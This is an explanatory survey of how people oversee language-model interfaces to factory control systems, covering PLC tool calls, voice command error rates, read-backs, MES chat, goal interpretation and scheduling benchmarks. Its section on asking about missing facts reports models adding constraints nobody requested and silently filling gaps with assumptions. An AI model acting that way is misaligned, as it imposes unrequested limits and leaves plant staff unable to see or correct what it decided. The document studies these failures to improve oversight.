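# Human oversight of autonomous industrial systems through natural-language interfaces

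## How factories are controlled and where language models fit

Human oversight of an autonomous industrial system means people set its goals, watch what it does and step in when it goes wrong. Factory staff have long done this through control panels, screens and planning software, each with its own menus and codes. A natural-language interface lets them type or speak ordinary sentences instead. For example, a shift leader writes "hold oven 2 at 185 degrees for the next batch", and software changes the oven's setting. This software is usually a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Which parts of the plant it can affect depends on which existing control systems it connects to.

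### The layers of industrial control

Most factories arrange their control systems in layers. Engineers commonly describe these layers with ISA-95, a standard for connecting business software to control systems. It has five levels, from 0 at the machinery to 4 in the office. The table shows these levels in an imaginary plant that paints metal brackets and bakes them in ovens. The time scales for Levels 2 to 4 come from *ISA-95*, a summary by the OPC Foundation, the industry body behind OPC UA. OPC UA is a communication standard that lets other software read and change the values held by industrial controllers.

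| Layer | Typical system | In the bracket plant | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4, business planning | Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software | Records an order for 500 brackets due on Friday and reserves the paint | Months, weeks, days |
| Level 3, manufacturing operations | Manufacturing execution system (MES), the software that tracks and directs work on the factory floor | Sends the batch to oven 2 on Wednesday's late shift | Days, shifts, hours, minutes, seconds |
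| Operator's screen | Human-machine interface and the supervisory software behind it | Shows the oven's temperature and lets an operator change the target | As fast as a person can read and react |
| Level 2, control | Programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs a machine in real time | Switches the heater on and off to hold 185 degrees | Fractions of a second |
| Levels 1 and 0, machinery | Sensors, actuators and the physical process itself | Thermometer, heater, hardening paint | Continuous |

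The operator's screen has no number in the table because descriptions of the stack disagree about it. The trade magazine Control Global puts the screen and its supervisory software at Level 2, while the OPC Foundation lists supervisory software at Level 3. *Incorporating Large Language Models into Production Systems for Enhanced Task Automation* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives both a level of their own. The numbering matters little here. People have traditionally interacted with the machine through the screen, and a language interface takes over part of that role.

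"Real time" also allows longer delays at higher levels of control. A PLC has to respond within a fraction of a second. For an MES, information is real-time if it arrives within a few seconds of the event, and for business planning, within a few hours of the end of a shift. So a manager can approve every purchase of paint, and a supervisor can probably approve every batch, but nobody can approve every command to switch a heater on or off. People have always overseen PLCs by setting limits in advance and watching the result.

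The upper layers also contain rules about which workers may take which actions. The OPC Foundation's *ISA-95 Summary* describes how an MES may check a worker's qualifications before letting them take an action. A language interface on top of an MES therefore has to identify the worker making each request, or the MES can't check their qualifications.

### From a sentence to a machine

*Foundation language models through the lens of manufacturing* (Aghaei and Ansari, 2026) defines language models as systems that predict how probable a sequence of words is, or generate new text from the text they receive. Text alone cannot operate a machine, so engineers use tool calls, which are structured requests from the model to run a predefined function, such as reading a temperature or starting a machine. The engineers give the model a list of functions with a short description of each. For the shift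 leader's sentence, the model might produce `set_temperature(oven=2, celsius=185)`. Conventional software reads that line, runs the function and writes 185 into the PLC, typically through OPC UA. The PLC then heats the oven exactly as it would if someone had entered the number on the screen.

Xia and colleagues built such a list for a modular production line in their laboratory at the University of Stuttgart. The function `conveyor_belt_run(direction, duration)` moves the belt for a set number of seconds, and `activate_material_holder()` grips the workpiece at the end of the belt. Other functions wait, do nothing, or alert a human supervisor. The model can run only the functions on the list, but it can still pick the wrong one or write 285 where the shift leader wrote 185.

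An agent is software that pursues a goal by repeatedly reading the state of its surroundings, choosing an action and checking the result. Software that makes one tool call and stops is not an agent. An agent with the goal of keeping the ovens busy would read the queue, start a batch, check the temperature and choose another action if oven 2 failed to heat up. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents and Agentic AI*, name four parts of an agent built on a language model: a profile that sets its role and limits, a memory of past interactions, a planning part that breaks a task into steps, and an action part that uses tools. In the Stuttgart laboratory, a manager agent drafts the process plan, and operator agents turn each step into function calls.

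A language model runs only when other software calls it, so it cannot watch a machine continuously. Xia and colleagues therefore give the model a log of timestamped events. If a holder grips a part for five seconds, the log contains one entry for the grip and another for the release. The log draws on a digital twin, a software model of a machine or plant that is updated with live data from the real one. Xia's related dissertation, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), concludes that the twin has to supply a description of the plant that a language model can read and the functions that the model can use to act.

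### Four things a person can decide

The person in charge of such a system can decide the goal, the rules, the plan or a single action. The goal is what production should achieve, such as finishing the brackets as early as possible or using as little energy as possible. The rules are conditions that every plan must meet, for instance that no oven may go above 200 degrees. The plan assigns jobs to machines and times. An action is one step, such as setting oven 2 to 185 degrees. The later sections cover single actions first, then goals and rules together, then plans, and finally agents that handle several of these at once.

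Everyday speech mixes up goals and rules. "Get the brackets out by Friday without overtime" sounds like a goal, but Friday may be a fixed deadline. Overtime may be forbidden, or the speaker may just dislike paying for it. In planning, a hard constraint is a condition that must hold, and a preference is one that can be traded against others. If the speaker doesn't specify which conditions are which, the software's interpretation will determine how each is treated.

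Operators can see a wrong temperature on their screens within minutes, but they can take weeks to notice a wrong goal, because the resulting plans all look sensible and are in fact good plans for the goal the software recorded.

For each decision, the plant also has to settle who holds decision authority, the right to put a decision into effect without asking anyone. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. For example, the shift leader confirms the proposed 185 degrees before the oven temperature changes. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. One plant may well use both, with a planner approving each weekly schedule and an agent starting individual batches while a supervisor watches. Watching protects the plant only if the supervisor notices trouble in time and can stop it, which is a question for human-factors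 research.

### Factory agents before and after language models

Factory agents are much older than language models. According to Ren and colleagues, the early ones were expert systems that followed chains of "if-then" rules and could not learn. Multi-agent systems came next, in which many small programs each managed, for example, one machine or one product. A classic way to coordinate them is the Contract Net Protocol, which R. G. Smith published in 1980. An agent with a job to place announces it, and the agents for suitable machines reply with bids, such as the earliest time each could finish. The announcing agent then awards the job to the best bidder. Because messages have a fixed format and bids follow rules that engineers wrote beforehand, someone can later work out why a particular machine got the job.

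The older multi-agent designs were rigid. Lim, Vogel-Heuser and Kovalenko (2024), in *Large Language Model-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*, observe that these designs relied on predefined algorithms to allocate tasks and communicate, and that researchers had done little to let them interpret instructions from human operators. Their own system kept the usual division into product agents and machine agents but ran each agent on GPT-4. In a simulation, a user described the steps for a part in plain English. The part's agent then sent the relevant machine code to the milling machine's agent, which called the function that did the work. GPT-4, now several generations old, completed all 50 trials of a two-step job and 86% of the 50 trials of a four-step job.

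Language models let people address factory agents directly, and let the agents use input that nobody had formatted for them, such as a maintenance log. But when agents divide up tasks by conversation, engineers no longer have a bidding formula to check afterwards.

### How mature the technology is

The most systematic count comes from Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (May 2026). They screened 2,341 publications and kept 88, each describing a concrete industrial system in which a language model or a similar model took part in decisions. They then graded the systems on the nine-step technology readiness scale, which runs from basic principles to operational use. Of these systems, 75.0% were in the middle band, from laboratory validation to demonstration. Only eight (9.1%) reached the top band, which begins with prototypes, so even those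 may not be in daily use. Only 19 of the 88 papers concern production and manufacturing control, and the others deal with power grids, product and chip design, logistics and similar fields.

Henkel and colleagues compared these systems with an earlier review of 145 publications on conventional software agents and digital twins in production. Interaction with humans appears in 65.9% of the newer systems, 37.1 percentage points more than in the earlier review. Negotiation, which was central to the old bidding protocols, fell by 39.0 points, to three of 88 systems. Planning dropped from 35.6% to 6.5% of recorded purposes and scheduling from 15.3% to 4.8%, while assistance to users, a purpose absent from the earlier review, accounted for 30.9%.

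Some of that drop comes from adding a large new category, user assistance, which reduces every other category's share. Without user assistance, machine control accounts for about 14%, close to its earlier 15.3%. Planning still accounts for only about 9%, so its decline seems real. Part of that decline may reflect a difference in subject, since the earlier review covered production and most of the newer papers do not. Henkel and colleagues suspect that unreliable output also discourages researchers from using language models for planning, and they consider conventional algorithms still superior for well-defined calculations such as scheduling. On that view, it is better for an algorithm to compute the schedule and a language model to translate between the algorithm and its users.

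The 88 papers most often report narrow testing as a limitation, such as testing only in simulations, at single sites or as proofs of concept (44 of 308 mentions). Hallucination (output that is fluent but false) and unstable results together account for 33 mentions, poor or scarce data for another 33, and computing cost and delay for 29. Misused tools and plans that cannot run account for 17. This problem may be worse than its rank suggests for a plant that sets its ovens through tool calls, and Henkel and colleagues warn against treating frequency as a measure of severity. Only 7 of the 98 suggestions for future work concern human oversight and feedback.

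The survey's search ended on 8 September 2025, and 80 of the 88 papers date from 2024 or 2025. The models in those papers are well behind those on sale at the end of 2026, so the complaints about hallucination may be partly out of date. Better models do not fix the problem of narrow testing, however. A literature search also cannot cover unpublished work, and companies that run such systems often have little reason to publish.

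Newer industry evidence suggests that only a few manufacturers have AI agents in live production. *The Great Acceleration* (2026), from the American industry group Manufacturers Alliance, surveyed about 100 manufacturing leaders early in the year. About 6% had brought agents into live production, 32% were running pilots and 39% were still looking for suitable workflows. The sample is small and includes people who run logistics and supply chains as well as plants. The share of companies whose agents can change a machine setting is presumably below 6%. Before they could start an AI pilot, 63% had to clean up and map their data.

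Other surveys report much higher figures because they count every kind of AI. Bitkom's *Industrie 4.0* (2026), the digital-industry association's representative survey of 555 German industrial companies with at least 100 employees, found that 40% used AI in production, little changed from 42% in *Industrie 4.0* (2025). The Manufacturing Leadership Council's *Survey* for 2026 found that 76% of manufacturers used vision systems and 66% used machine learning. Such totals include systems that don't take instructions in natural language, such as cameras that detect scratched paint.

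Research from October 2026 still shows a gap between demonstrations and practical use in factories. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) gave each module of a six-module factory its own agent, which operates the module through OPC UA, and tested the system in simulation on nine production challenges. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), an overview from the same month, attributes the difficulty of deploying general-purpose agents directly in factories to changing environments, complex physical constraints and strict reliability requirements.

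## From a spoken command to a machine setting

Suppose a motor is running at 120 revolutions per minute and the operator says "reduce the speed by 10". Speech recognition software turns the sound into text, and a language model turns the text into a tool call, as in the oven example. This time the function looks up the current speed, subtracts 10 and writes 110 to the PLC through OPC UA. The model then uses the result to write a reply, which a speech synthesiser reads aloud.

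An error at one step passes through the later ones. If the model mistakenly produces a call to raise the speed, OPC UA will deliver the call and the PLC will speed up the motor.

### Three tools and a list of variables

Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues built and tested such a chain in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026). They put a list of variables in the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every request, and did not train the model on any machine. The list gives each variable's name, OPC UA address and data type. For example, "temperature" has the address `ns=4;i=12` and holds a whole number.

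The model has three tools. The read tool fetches a value, the write tool replaces it with a new one, and the adjust tool changes it by an amount or a percentage. To lower a setting of 120 by 10 without the adjust tool, the model would have to read the value, work out 110 and write that. The adjust tool does the subtraction in ordinary Python code. Hofmann and colleagues kept arithmetic out of the model because this lowers the risk of an invented number, gives the same result every time and lets a smaller model do the job.

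The model still has to interpret the sentence. "Reduce the speed by 10" could mean by 10 revolutions or by 10 percent, which would be 12 revolutions at a speed of 120. The model also has to turn "reduce" into a minus sign, because the adjust tool takes a single positive or negative number.

### Fifty commands on a Siemens controller

The test used a Siemens S7-1500, a common industrial PLC, with four variables: a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. GPT-5 wrote 50 commands, which the researchers reviewed. Fifteen commands changed one variable, fifteen changed two, ten changed three and ten changed all four. The researchers gave the commands as text instead of speech. They logged all four values after each command and counted the command as correct only if every affected value was right.

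GPT-5 mini got 49 of the 50 right (98%), and GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano got 48 each (96%). Two open-weight models running on a local workstation, gpt-oss 20B and Qwen3 32B, got 45 each (90%). One failure changes a score by two percentage points, so the ranking of the three GPT-5 models means very little.

| Error | Times | Example of a command | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost minus sign | 9 | "Reduce speed by 10 and write 'Reset' in tf2" | GPT-5 raised the speed by 10 |
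| Action done twice | 3 | "Increase speed by 20 and set tf2 = 'Done'" | Qwen3 raised the speed by 40 |
| Verb misread | 2 | "Drop motorspeed 5 and tf1 = 'Empty'" | GPT-5 nano set the speed to 5 |
| Wrong tool | 1 | "Adjust motorspeed to 30 and reduce temperature by 100" | gpt-oss raised the speed by 30 |
| Question instead of action | 1 | The 48th command | GPT-5 mini asked for confirmation |

The table has 16 errors for 15 failed commands because one GPT-5 failure appears under two headings.

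Losing the minus sign makes the motor speed up instead of slowing down. The operator wanted 110 and gets 130, which is further from the target than the original 120. A range limit won't stop the change if both speeds are normal for the machine. The design of the tool probably contributed to the error. With separate functions for increasing and decreasing the speed, the model could match the operator's verb to a function name and would not need a sign.

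Repeating an action matters only for relative changes. Qwen3 added 20 to the speed twice, which gave the wrong speed. It also wrote "Done" into the text field twice, but the repetition had no effect. A command to set the speed to an exact value is safer in this respect.

Even at 96% accuracy, someone who uses the system all day will probably encounter an error. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 commands is 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87%. That chance is 64% at 98% accuracy and over 99% at 90% accuracy. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model and newer ones would probably do better, but even at 99.9% accuracy the chance would be about 5%.

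Errors are probably not independent, though. Four of the five models failed on the 48th command. Staff who use the same few phrases every day might therefore never encounter an error, or might encounter the same one every shift.

### When the model asks instead of acting

On that 48th command, GPT-5 set the right values, three models set wrong ones, and GPT-5 mini replied with a request for confirmation. Hofmann and colleagues had decided beforehand to count such requests as errors, so this one was scored the same as a wrong setting. In a plant, the operator would have needed a few seconds to answer it.

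The rule is reasonable, since a model that asked about every command would be useless. But anyone who picks a model by this score has a reason to prefer one that guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that most tests reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty, so developers who optimise for those tests produce models that guess.

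A test can reward an agent for asking questions without rewarding it for asking constantly. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks for agents in simulated software. The agent should act in one version of each pair, but in the other, a single change, such as a missing detail, means it should refuse or ask. An agent scores only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

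The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. They were no more likely to hold back when a task would change something than when it only required a report. None of the tasks involved a factory PLC, and newer models have since come out, but the result gives little reason to trust a model to ask at the right moment.

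### Which machine does "it" mean?

People on a factory floor leave a lot unsaid. Connected Everything's *Investigating spoken dialogue to support manufacturing processes* describes a voice-controlled robot demonstrator built by researchers in a University of Sheffield project. Exact commands such as "move right arm up" felt awkward. "Back a bit", "towards me" and "pass the spanner" worked better for users, but their meaning depends on where the speaker is standing and which spanner is in reach, and a transcript doesn't include that information.

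When a request leaves something out, language models tend to fill the gap without saying so. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports an experiment with questions that referred to something that was not provided. Of 471 attempted answers, only 27 (5.7%) stated an assumption or noted that something was missing, and 52% of the answers were wrong. Wrong answers to these questions were hedged about as often as wrong answers to complete questions, so the wording gave little warning. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) concludes that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

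Those experiments used general questions. A machine interface has an advantage because the plant's machines are already listed. If an operator says "turn the oven down" in a hall with two ovens, conventional software can find both in the list of variables and ask which one the operator means. This works even if the model has already picked one, provided the software checks the operator's words as well as the model's call. A headset or terminal assigned to one machine would remove much of the ambiguity before anyone speaks.

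### Speech on the factory floor

After the typed test, Hofmann and colleagues added speech to their system and moved it to a working machine that spray-coats bundles of wire. A robot arm carries the spray head along the bundle. Operators speak mostly German. Whisper large-v3, a speech recognition model, transcribes each request, and a small Qwen3 model turns it into function calls.

Given the command "Start the process, but with 20% higher speed", the language model produces two calls. One raises the application speed by 20 percent, and the other writes "Apply Coating" to a text variable, which signals the PLC to start. The same model then composes an answer from the request and the results. Everything runs locally on one graphics processor. Hofmann and colleagues showed that the coating machine could carry out several spoken commands in a row, but reported no error rate.

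In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) measured how much transcription adds to the risk. They gave a small language model 594 requests, first as correct text and then as transcripts of synthetic speech. With Whisper large-v3, which got 6.3% of the words wrong, correct decisions fell from 82.3% to 74.9%. They then altered the text of 210 requests, one edit at a time. Changing a minor word such as "the" reduced accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 21.9 points for a number and 25.7 for a negation. Machine commands are short and full of numbers, so an average word error rate probably understates the danger in a factory.

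Noise makes transcription worse. *LUMO (Lightweight Unified Multilingual Orchestrator)* (2026) describes a voice assistant for a very small computer. Its word error rate was 4.1% in a quiet room at 30 decibels and 14.2% in a public place at 70. Many workshops are louder than 70 decibels. *Audio2Tool* (Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues, 2026) tested spoken commands for cars, homes and wearable devices, and found that babble, mechanical hum and sudden bangs all reduced performance considerably.

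When two people are speaking, the software may carry out the wrong person's command. Of the systems Pahwa and colleagues tested, the one that handled this best chose the right tool for 87.9% of simple commands, but for only 50.5% when someone else was giving a command in the background. Overheard conversation could also cause errors, since *From Text to Voice* (2026) reports that most models do worse on speech that requires no tool call than on speech that requires one.

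Evidence from actual factories is limited. The Sheffield researchers recorded a role-played conversation in a very noisy metals plant and judged two recognition systems usable after some adaptation, but their summary gives no error rates. In *Intuitive machine control using speech recognition*, the German research institute Fraunhofer IDMT says its system works reliably on noisy floors with headsets or directional microphones and noise cancelling. *Lend me an Ear* (2026), however, reports that software for cleaning up recordings performs worse in strong background noise, and proposes mounting microphones on a robot arm that moves them to a better position.

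Another approach is to restrict what a misheard sentence can do. *EBuddy* (Banfi, Felici and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant for inspecting and repairing turbine parts. An expert first defines the stages of the job and the commands that are valid at each stage. The software compares the recognized speech with the commands for the current stage and does nothing if none is close enough. A worker processing a scan therefore can't start a different procedure by accident, unless the expert has made that procedure available at that stage.

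In a pilot with six people, users worked for 320 minutes with the assistant, compared with 868 minutes when they did the job manually under an expert's guidance. Setting up the assistant took the expert 770 minutes. Banfi and colleagues did not report how often the software misheard someone. A fixed list also removes much of the freedom that makes language models attractive, and it doesn't prevent errors such as "20 percent" in place of "30 percent".

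### Read-back and what it costs

With a read-back, the system repeats its interpretation of an instruction and waits for confirmation before acting. For the motor, it might display "Speed, machine 1: from 120 to 110. Confirm?" Unlike a clarifying question, a read-back appears every time, even when the model detects no ambiguity. GPT-5 expressed no uncertainty when it lost the minus sign, but an operator who saw "from 120 to 130" could have stopped the change. The same display would reveal a misread verb, a wrong tool, a misheard number or the wrong machine.

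Operator confirmation would not catch a repeated action, because the operator confirms a correct change and the software then makes it twice. To prevent that, the software has to accept each confirmed call only once.

The read-back should come from the tool call and the machine's current value. If the model writes the read-back freely, it may repeat the operator's sentence and hide a mistake in the call. The coating machine's spoken answer comes after the change, so it is not a read-back, but it can still help the operator notice an error if it reflects the machine's real state. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of voice-controlled software, distinguishes between producing a call, sending it and finding out what happened. For a motor, the last step means reading the speed from the PLC again.

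People also miss errors in read-backs. In air traffic control, which has used read-backs for decades, the pilot repeats an instruction and the controller listens for mistakes. A 1994 analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) covered 48 hours of recordings from ten control towers. Fewer than 1% of read-backs contained an error, but controllers missed 7 of the 19 errors. The most common error was confusing the left and right runways of the same number, whose names differ by one word. In 27% of cases, pilots only acknowledged the message, for example with "roger", which gave the controller nothing to check.

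Nineteen errors is a small sample, and factory operators may not catch errors at the same rate as air traffic controllers. As a rough illustration, suppose operators also missed 37% of the errors in read-backs. A model with 96% accuracy would then make an uncorrected error in about 1.5% of commands. Over 50 commands, the chance of at least one uncorrected error would fall from 87% without read-backs to just over half with them.

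Long instructions are harder to check. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, found that pilots made more read-back errors once a message covered two or more topics, such as altitude and speed. They recommended no more than three topics per message. An operator who can see the settings on a screen doesn't have to remember them, but someone who changes four settings in one sentence still has to compare four values with what they meant.

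All this takes time, and saving time is a large part of the reason for using speech. *Evaluating the Efficiency of Voice Control as Human Machine Interface in Production* (Norda, Engel and colleagues, 2024) compared voice with touchscreens for typical milling-machine and robot commands. Voice began to save time when the touchscreen needed one additional menu level or three interactions. For a command five menus deep, voice was up to 67% faster.

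If changing a setting several screens deep takes 15 seconds by touch and 5 by voice, adding a 4-second read-back to confirm the command still leaves voice taking 40% less time. For a setting on the first screen, the same read-back would probably make voice slower than touch. Requests that only read a value need no confirmation, so operators can save their attention for changes.

### Chat with MES

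The same method can operate factory software instead of a machine. *Chat with MES* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) connected GPT-4o to a simulated MES for a clothing factory so that workers and managers could place orders, check stock or assign work by typing a request.

The system first replaces the names in a request with those in the database. For example, it changes "Hong Kong Polytechnic University" to "PolyU" if that is the name in the customer list. If nothing matches, it asks the user. Next, the model plans a series of steps. A step can call a tool, run a command in SQL (the standard language for reading and changing databases), or have the model reason or calculate. The software then carries out the steps in order, filling in details from earlier results.

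Yuan and colleagues instruct the model to prefer tools because the tools contain the factory's rules. For instance, assigning a task to a worker also requires recording the material for it. A model that writes its own SQL command could assign the task without recording the material.

The test used 55 requests, most of which only asked for information. The system handled 80% correctly, compared with 60% for GPT-4o writing a single SQL command. Its accuracy fell to 70.9% without name substitution and to 61.8% without step-by-step planning. Seven of the full system's 11 failures came from a wrong plan or a misunderstood request, and none came from a wrong name. With the older GPT-3.5, the full system handled only 16% correctly.

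The 80% figure may be too high because the researchers produced the reference answers by correcting the system's own output, and because GPT-4o was both the model under test and the judge. The figure also gives a failed stock query the same weight as a failed change to an order, although only the failed change can disrupt production.

One example shows the danger of a long plan. A user asks for an earlier delivery of a dress order, which means changing the schedule. The model plans 20 steps, 15 of them SQL commands. Step 9 stops the existing cutting tasks, but only step 19 checks whether there is enough material, so any shortage would be found after those tasks had stopped. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their tests, where seven models cancelled a flight before detecting that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

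Yuan and colleagues consider their system far from ready for real factories. They propose a confirmation step that shows every operation in full, after which a user who answers "YES" takes responsibility for the outcome. That seems fair for a change from 120 to 110, but much less so for 15 SQL commands, which few garment workers could check. The confirmation step could instead list the tasks that would stop and start, along with any shortage of material, which workers could judge.

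## Turning a stated goal into production objectives

A production goal needs more interpretation than a machine setting. Suppose the manager of the bracket plant types "get the urgent order out without running up costs". Planning software can't use that sentence as it stands, because it needs quantities to calculate and conditions to test.

An objective is a quantity that a plan should make as small or as large as possible. The manager's sentence suggests two objectives, the time until the urgent order is ready and the cost of getting it ready. The hard constraints mostly come from the plant. For example, an oven holds one batch at a time, and paint has to go on before baking. The manager may also have preferences that nobody has written down, such as avoiding overtime.

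Much of the sentence is still open to interpretation. "Out" could mean ready for collection or loaded on the truck. "Costs" could mean only overtime and electricity, or it could include penalties for delivering other customers' orders late. "Without running up" could mean that the budget is fixed, or that the manager prefers to spend little but would pay more if necessary.

### Ranking, weighting and capping

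Suppose only two schedules are possible. Schedule A takes 8 hours and costs €1,200, while Schedule B takes 10 hours and costs €900. The choice depends on how the software combines the time and cost objectives.

With ranked (lexicographic) objectives, the software first finds the best possible value of the most important objective, then uses the second only to choose among schedules that tie on the first. It picks schedule B if cost is ranked first and schedule A if time is ranked first.

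With weighted objectives, the software multiplies each quantity by a weight and adds the results. If an hour is worth v euros, it minimises cost + v × hours. The total is 1,200 + 8v for A and 900 + 10v for B. The software picks A when 2v is more than 300, which means an hour is worth more than €150.

The software can also turn one objective into a hard constraint, such as a budget or a deadline, and optimise the other.

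| How the software interprets the sentence | Schedule it picks |
|---|---|
| Lowest cost first, then shortest time | B |
| Shortest time first, then lowest cost | A |
| Weighted, with an hour worth €100 | B (total 1,900, against 2,000 for A) |
| Weighted, with an hour worth €200 | A (total 2,800, against 2,900 for B) |
| At most €1,000, then as fast as possible | B |
| At most 9 hours, then as cheap as possible | A |

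The manager's sentence is compatible with all six rows.

Ranking objectives ignores how much worse the lower-ranked ones get. If time comes first, a schedule that is one minute faster than A wins even if it costs €5,000. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) gives a real example from the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, with 449 orders and 284 couriers. When couriers' travel time to restaurants was ranked first, it totalled 336 minutes, but deliveries were a total of 1,629 minutes late. Giving equal weight to travel time, late deliveries and late pickups led to 476 minutes of travel and 368 minutes of lateness.

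The effect of the weights depends on the units. If the software gives equal weight to hours and euros, it treats an hour as worth €1 and picks B. If it measures time in seconds instead, equal weights make an hour worth €3,600, and it picks A. A request to "balance time and cost equally" therefore has no definite meaning until someone has put both on a common scale.

A weighted sum can also miss a reasonable compromise. Suppose schedule C takes 9 hours and costs €1,100. C beats A only if an hour is worth less than €100, and beats B only if an hour is worth more than €200. No value satisfies both conditions, so no choice of weights will select C. Choosing the fastest schedule within a budget of €1,150 would select C, because A is too expensive and B is slower. Someone who adjusts the weights and sees only A and B could easily conclude that no schedule lies between them.

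### Asking about what is missing

Software can ask the manager some of these questions before it plans anything. *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines the questions that matter as those about "formulation-critical" facts, whose values can change the structure of the planning problem. It treats a request as complete when every plausible way of filling its gaps leads to the same structure. "15,000 production hours available" is clear enough, because available hours are an upper limit. "Demand is 1,000 units" is ambiguous, because the plant may have to deliver all of them on time or may be allowed to deliver some later.

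To test language models on this, Ge and colleagues took 100 fully described planning problems and removed about half of the eligible facts about objectives, constraints and assumptions, 178 in total. They left the business setting and the numbers visible. An agent could then question a simulated user who answered only the question asked. The agent got credit for a missing fact only if it asked about that fact, or checked its own assumption about it, before declaring itself ready.

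Strong models often stopped asking questions too early or filled gaps with unstated assumptions. For example, a model might add a constraint nobody asked for, such as requiring every delivery vehicle to return to the depot. Ge and colleagues' method keeps a list of open gaps and uses it to decide whether to ask another question. When the agent offered a choice of answers, the method recovered far more of the missing facts than other methods did, but with open questions it was only about as good as the strongest earlier methods. That is some reason to ask the manager "Is €1,000 a fixed limit or a target?" instead of "What is your budget policy?"

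The manager can probably say whether Friday is a fixed deadline. But the choice between A and B depends on whether an hour is worth more than €150, and few managers have a figure in mind. If the customer charges a late fee of €200 an hour, the fee largely determines the value of an hour. Otherwise, a manager asked directly for the number may only guess.

### Letting the planner compare real options

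Decision analysts usually avoid asking for such numbers and instead have people compare specific alternatives. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) explains why. People tend to state requirements as separate cutoffs, and an option that fails any one of them is rejected. When they judge complete options, they let a strength in one respect make up for a weakness in another. A manager who insisted on "no more than €1,000" may happily accept €1,020 after seeing that the extra €20 saves six hours.

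In ParetoChat, a system Ceyhan built, the user types a request and a language model turns it into weights, a ranking, a target or a set of limits. A conventional solver, which is optimization software, then uses these to search for the best plan. The language model presents the plan, explains how it interpreted the request and prompts the user for feedback, which it uses in the next attempt.

In a demonstration with 14 possible delivery plans, the user first asked for a balance between cost and delivery time, and the system offered a plan that cost €9,000 with an average delivery time of 36 minutes. The user then asked for about 30 minutes, and the system offered 34 minutes for €25,000. That was too expensive, so the user asked for something in between and got 35 minutes for €14,000. Over these three rounds, the user learned roughly how much it costs to cut a minute from the average delivery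 time, without having to assign weights to cost and time.

The second answer was misleading, however. According to the system's explanation, it had searched for a delivery time as close as possible to 30 minutes. The list contained a plan that took exactly 30 minutes and cost €100,000. Few people would want that plan, but the user had no way of knowing it existed.

Seeing alternatives can also change what people ask for. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) describes a simulated parent who discussed school start times with a planning agent. The agent tried the earliest start, 7:50, and then 8:40, and showed how each affected the rest of the district. The original schedule, which had the latest start, turned out to suit the parent best. Carrying out the first request without discussion would have made the parent worse off.

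### When "minimise" means two different things

The Just Eat Takeaway sessions show how a model can misinterpret a simple request. A user asked for "a solution that minimizes pickup duration", and the model ranked pickup duration first. When the user made the same request about delivery delay, the model used a weighted sum with 80% of the weight on delay. The user asked twice more for the minimum possible delay and got weighted sums both times. The model switched to a ranking only when the user asked for the "lexicographic method" by name.

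The mistake did little damage in this case. Total delay was 288 minutes with the first weights and 285 with either the last weights or the ranking. With other data the gap could have been large, and the user could not have detected it from the results alone. Ceyhan concludes that such a system has to show its weights and rankings and let users correct them. This helps only users who understand them, and a factory planner would probably get more from "delay comes first, however far the couriers have to travel" than from a list of priority numbers.

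To measure the quality of the final choice, Ceyhan replaced the user with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A hidden formula scored each solution the model viewed, and the model had to find one with a high score. With ParetoChat, it viewed five to seven solutions per session on average, compared with roughly 9 to 25 for two established interactive methods, and its final choices were worse in many of the tests. On one problem with three objectives, it found the best solution in only 1 of 30 sessions, and in 9 of 30 when Ceyhan told it to continue for at least 15 rounds. Real planners would probably stop much earlier. Ceyhan notes that people often quit such procedures after a few rounds because they are satisfied or tired.

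Another possibility is to let the model choose. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025) give a language model a description of what someone wants and a long list of finished options, such as exam timetables. In one version, the model repeatedly adjusts a scoring formula. In the other, it runs a tournament between the options. The formula works very well when the person's preferences fit its form, but the tournament is more reliable overall. Letting the model choose saves effort when there are hundreds of options, but the person no longer sees what it rejected. For a factory, it would be safer to have the model shortlist three or four schedules that differ clearly in time and cost, and let the planner choose.

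### When the model writes the schedule

Once the objectives and constraints are clear, a language model can either write the schedule's start times itself or write a formal description of the problem and have a solver calculate them.

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested the first route with 13 models and 1,132 scheduling problems described in English. The problems came from established collections covering factories, projects, nurses and universities. In the factory problems, each job passes through several machines in a fixed order, and each machine handles one job at a time. The researchers told the models to output only the schedule, without using tools or solvers. Conventional software then checked each schedule against every hard constraint.

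GPT-5.5 did best, producing valid schedules for 55.9% of the problems. Gemini 3 Flash Preview came second with 29.5%, and the average across all models was 15.2%. Results varied widely by problem type. GPT-5.5 solved 98.1% of the factory problems, while seven of the 13 models solved none. On project schedules, in which tasks compete for limited resources, GPT-5.5 solved 22.0% of the standard problems and 56.7% of those that offer several ways to carry out each task.

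A schedule can pass a check of the hard constraints and still be bad. Half of GPT-5.5's valid schedules were within about 10% of the best known result, but a few were so bad that the average was 741% worse than that result.

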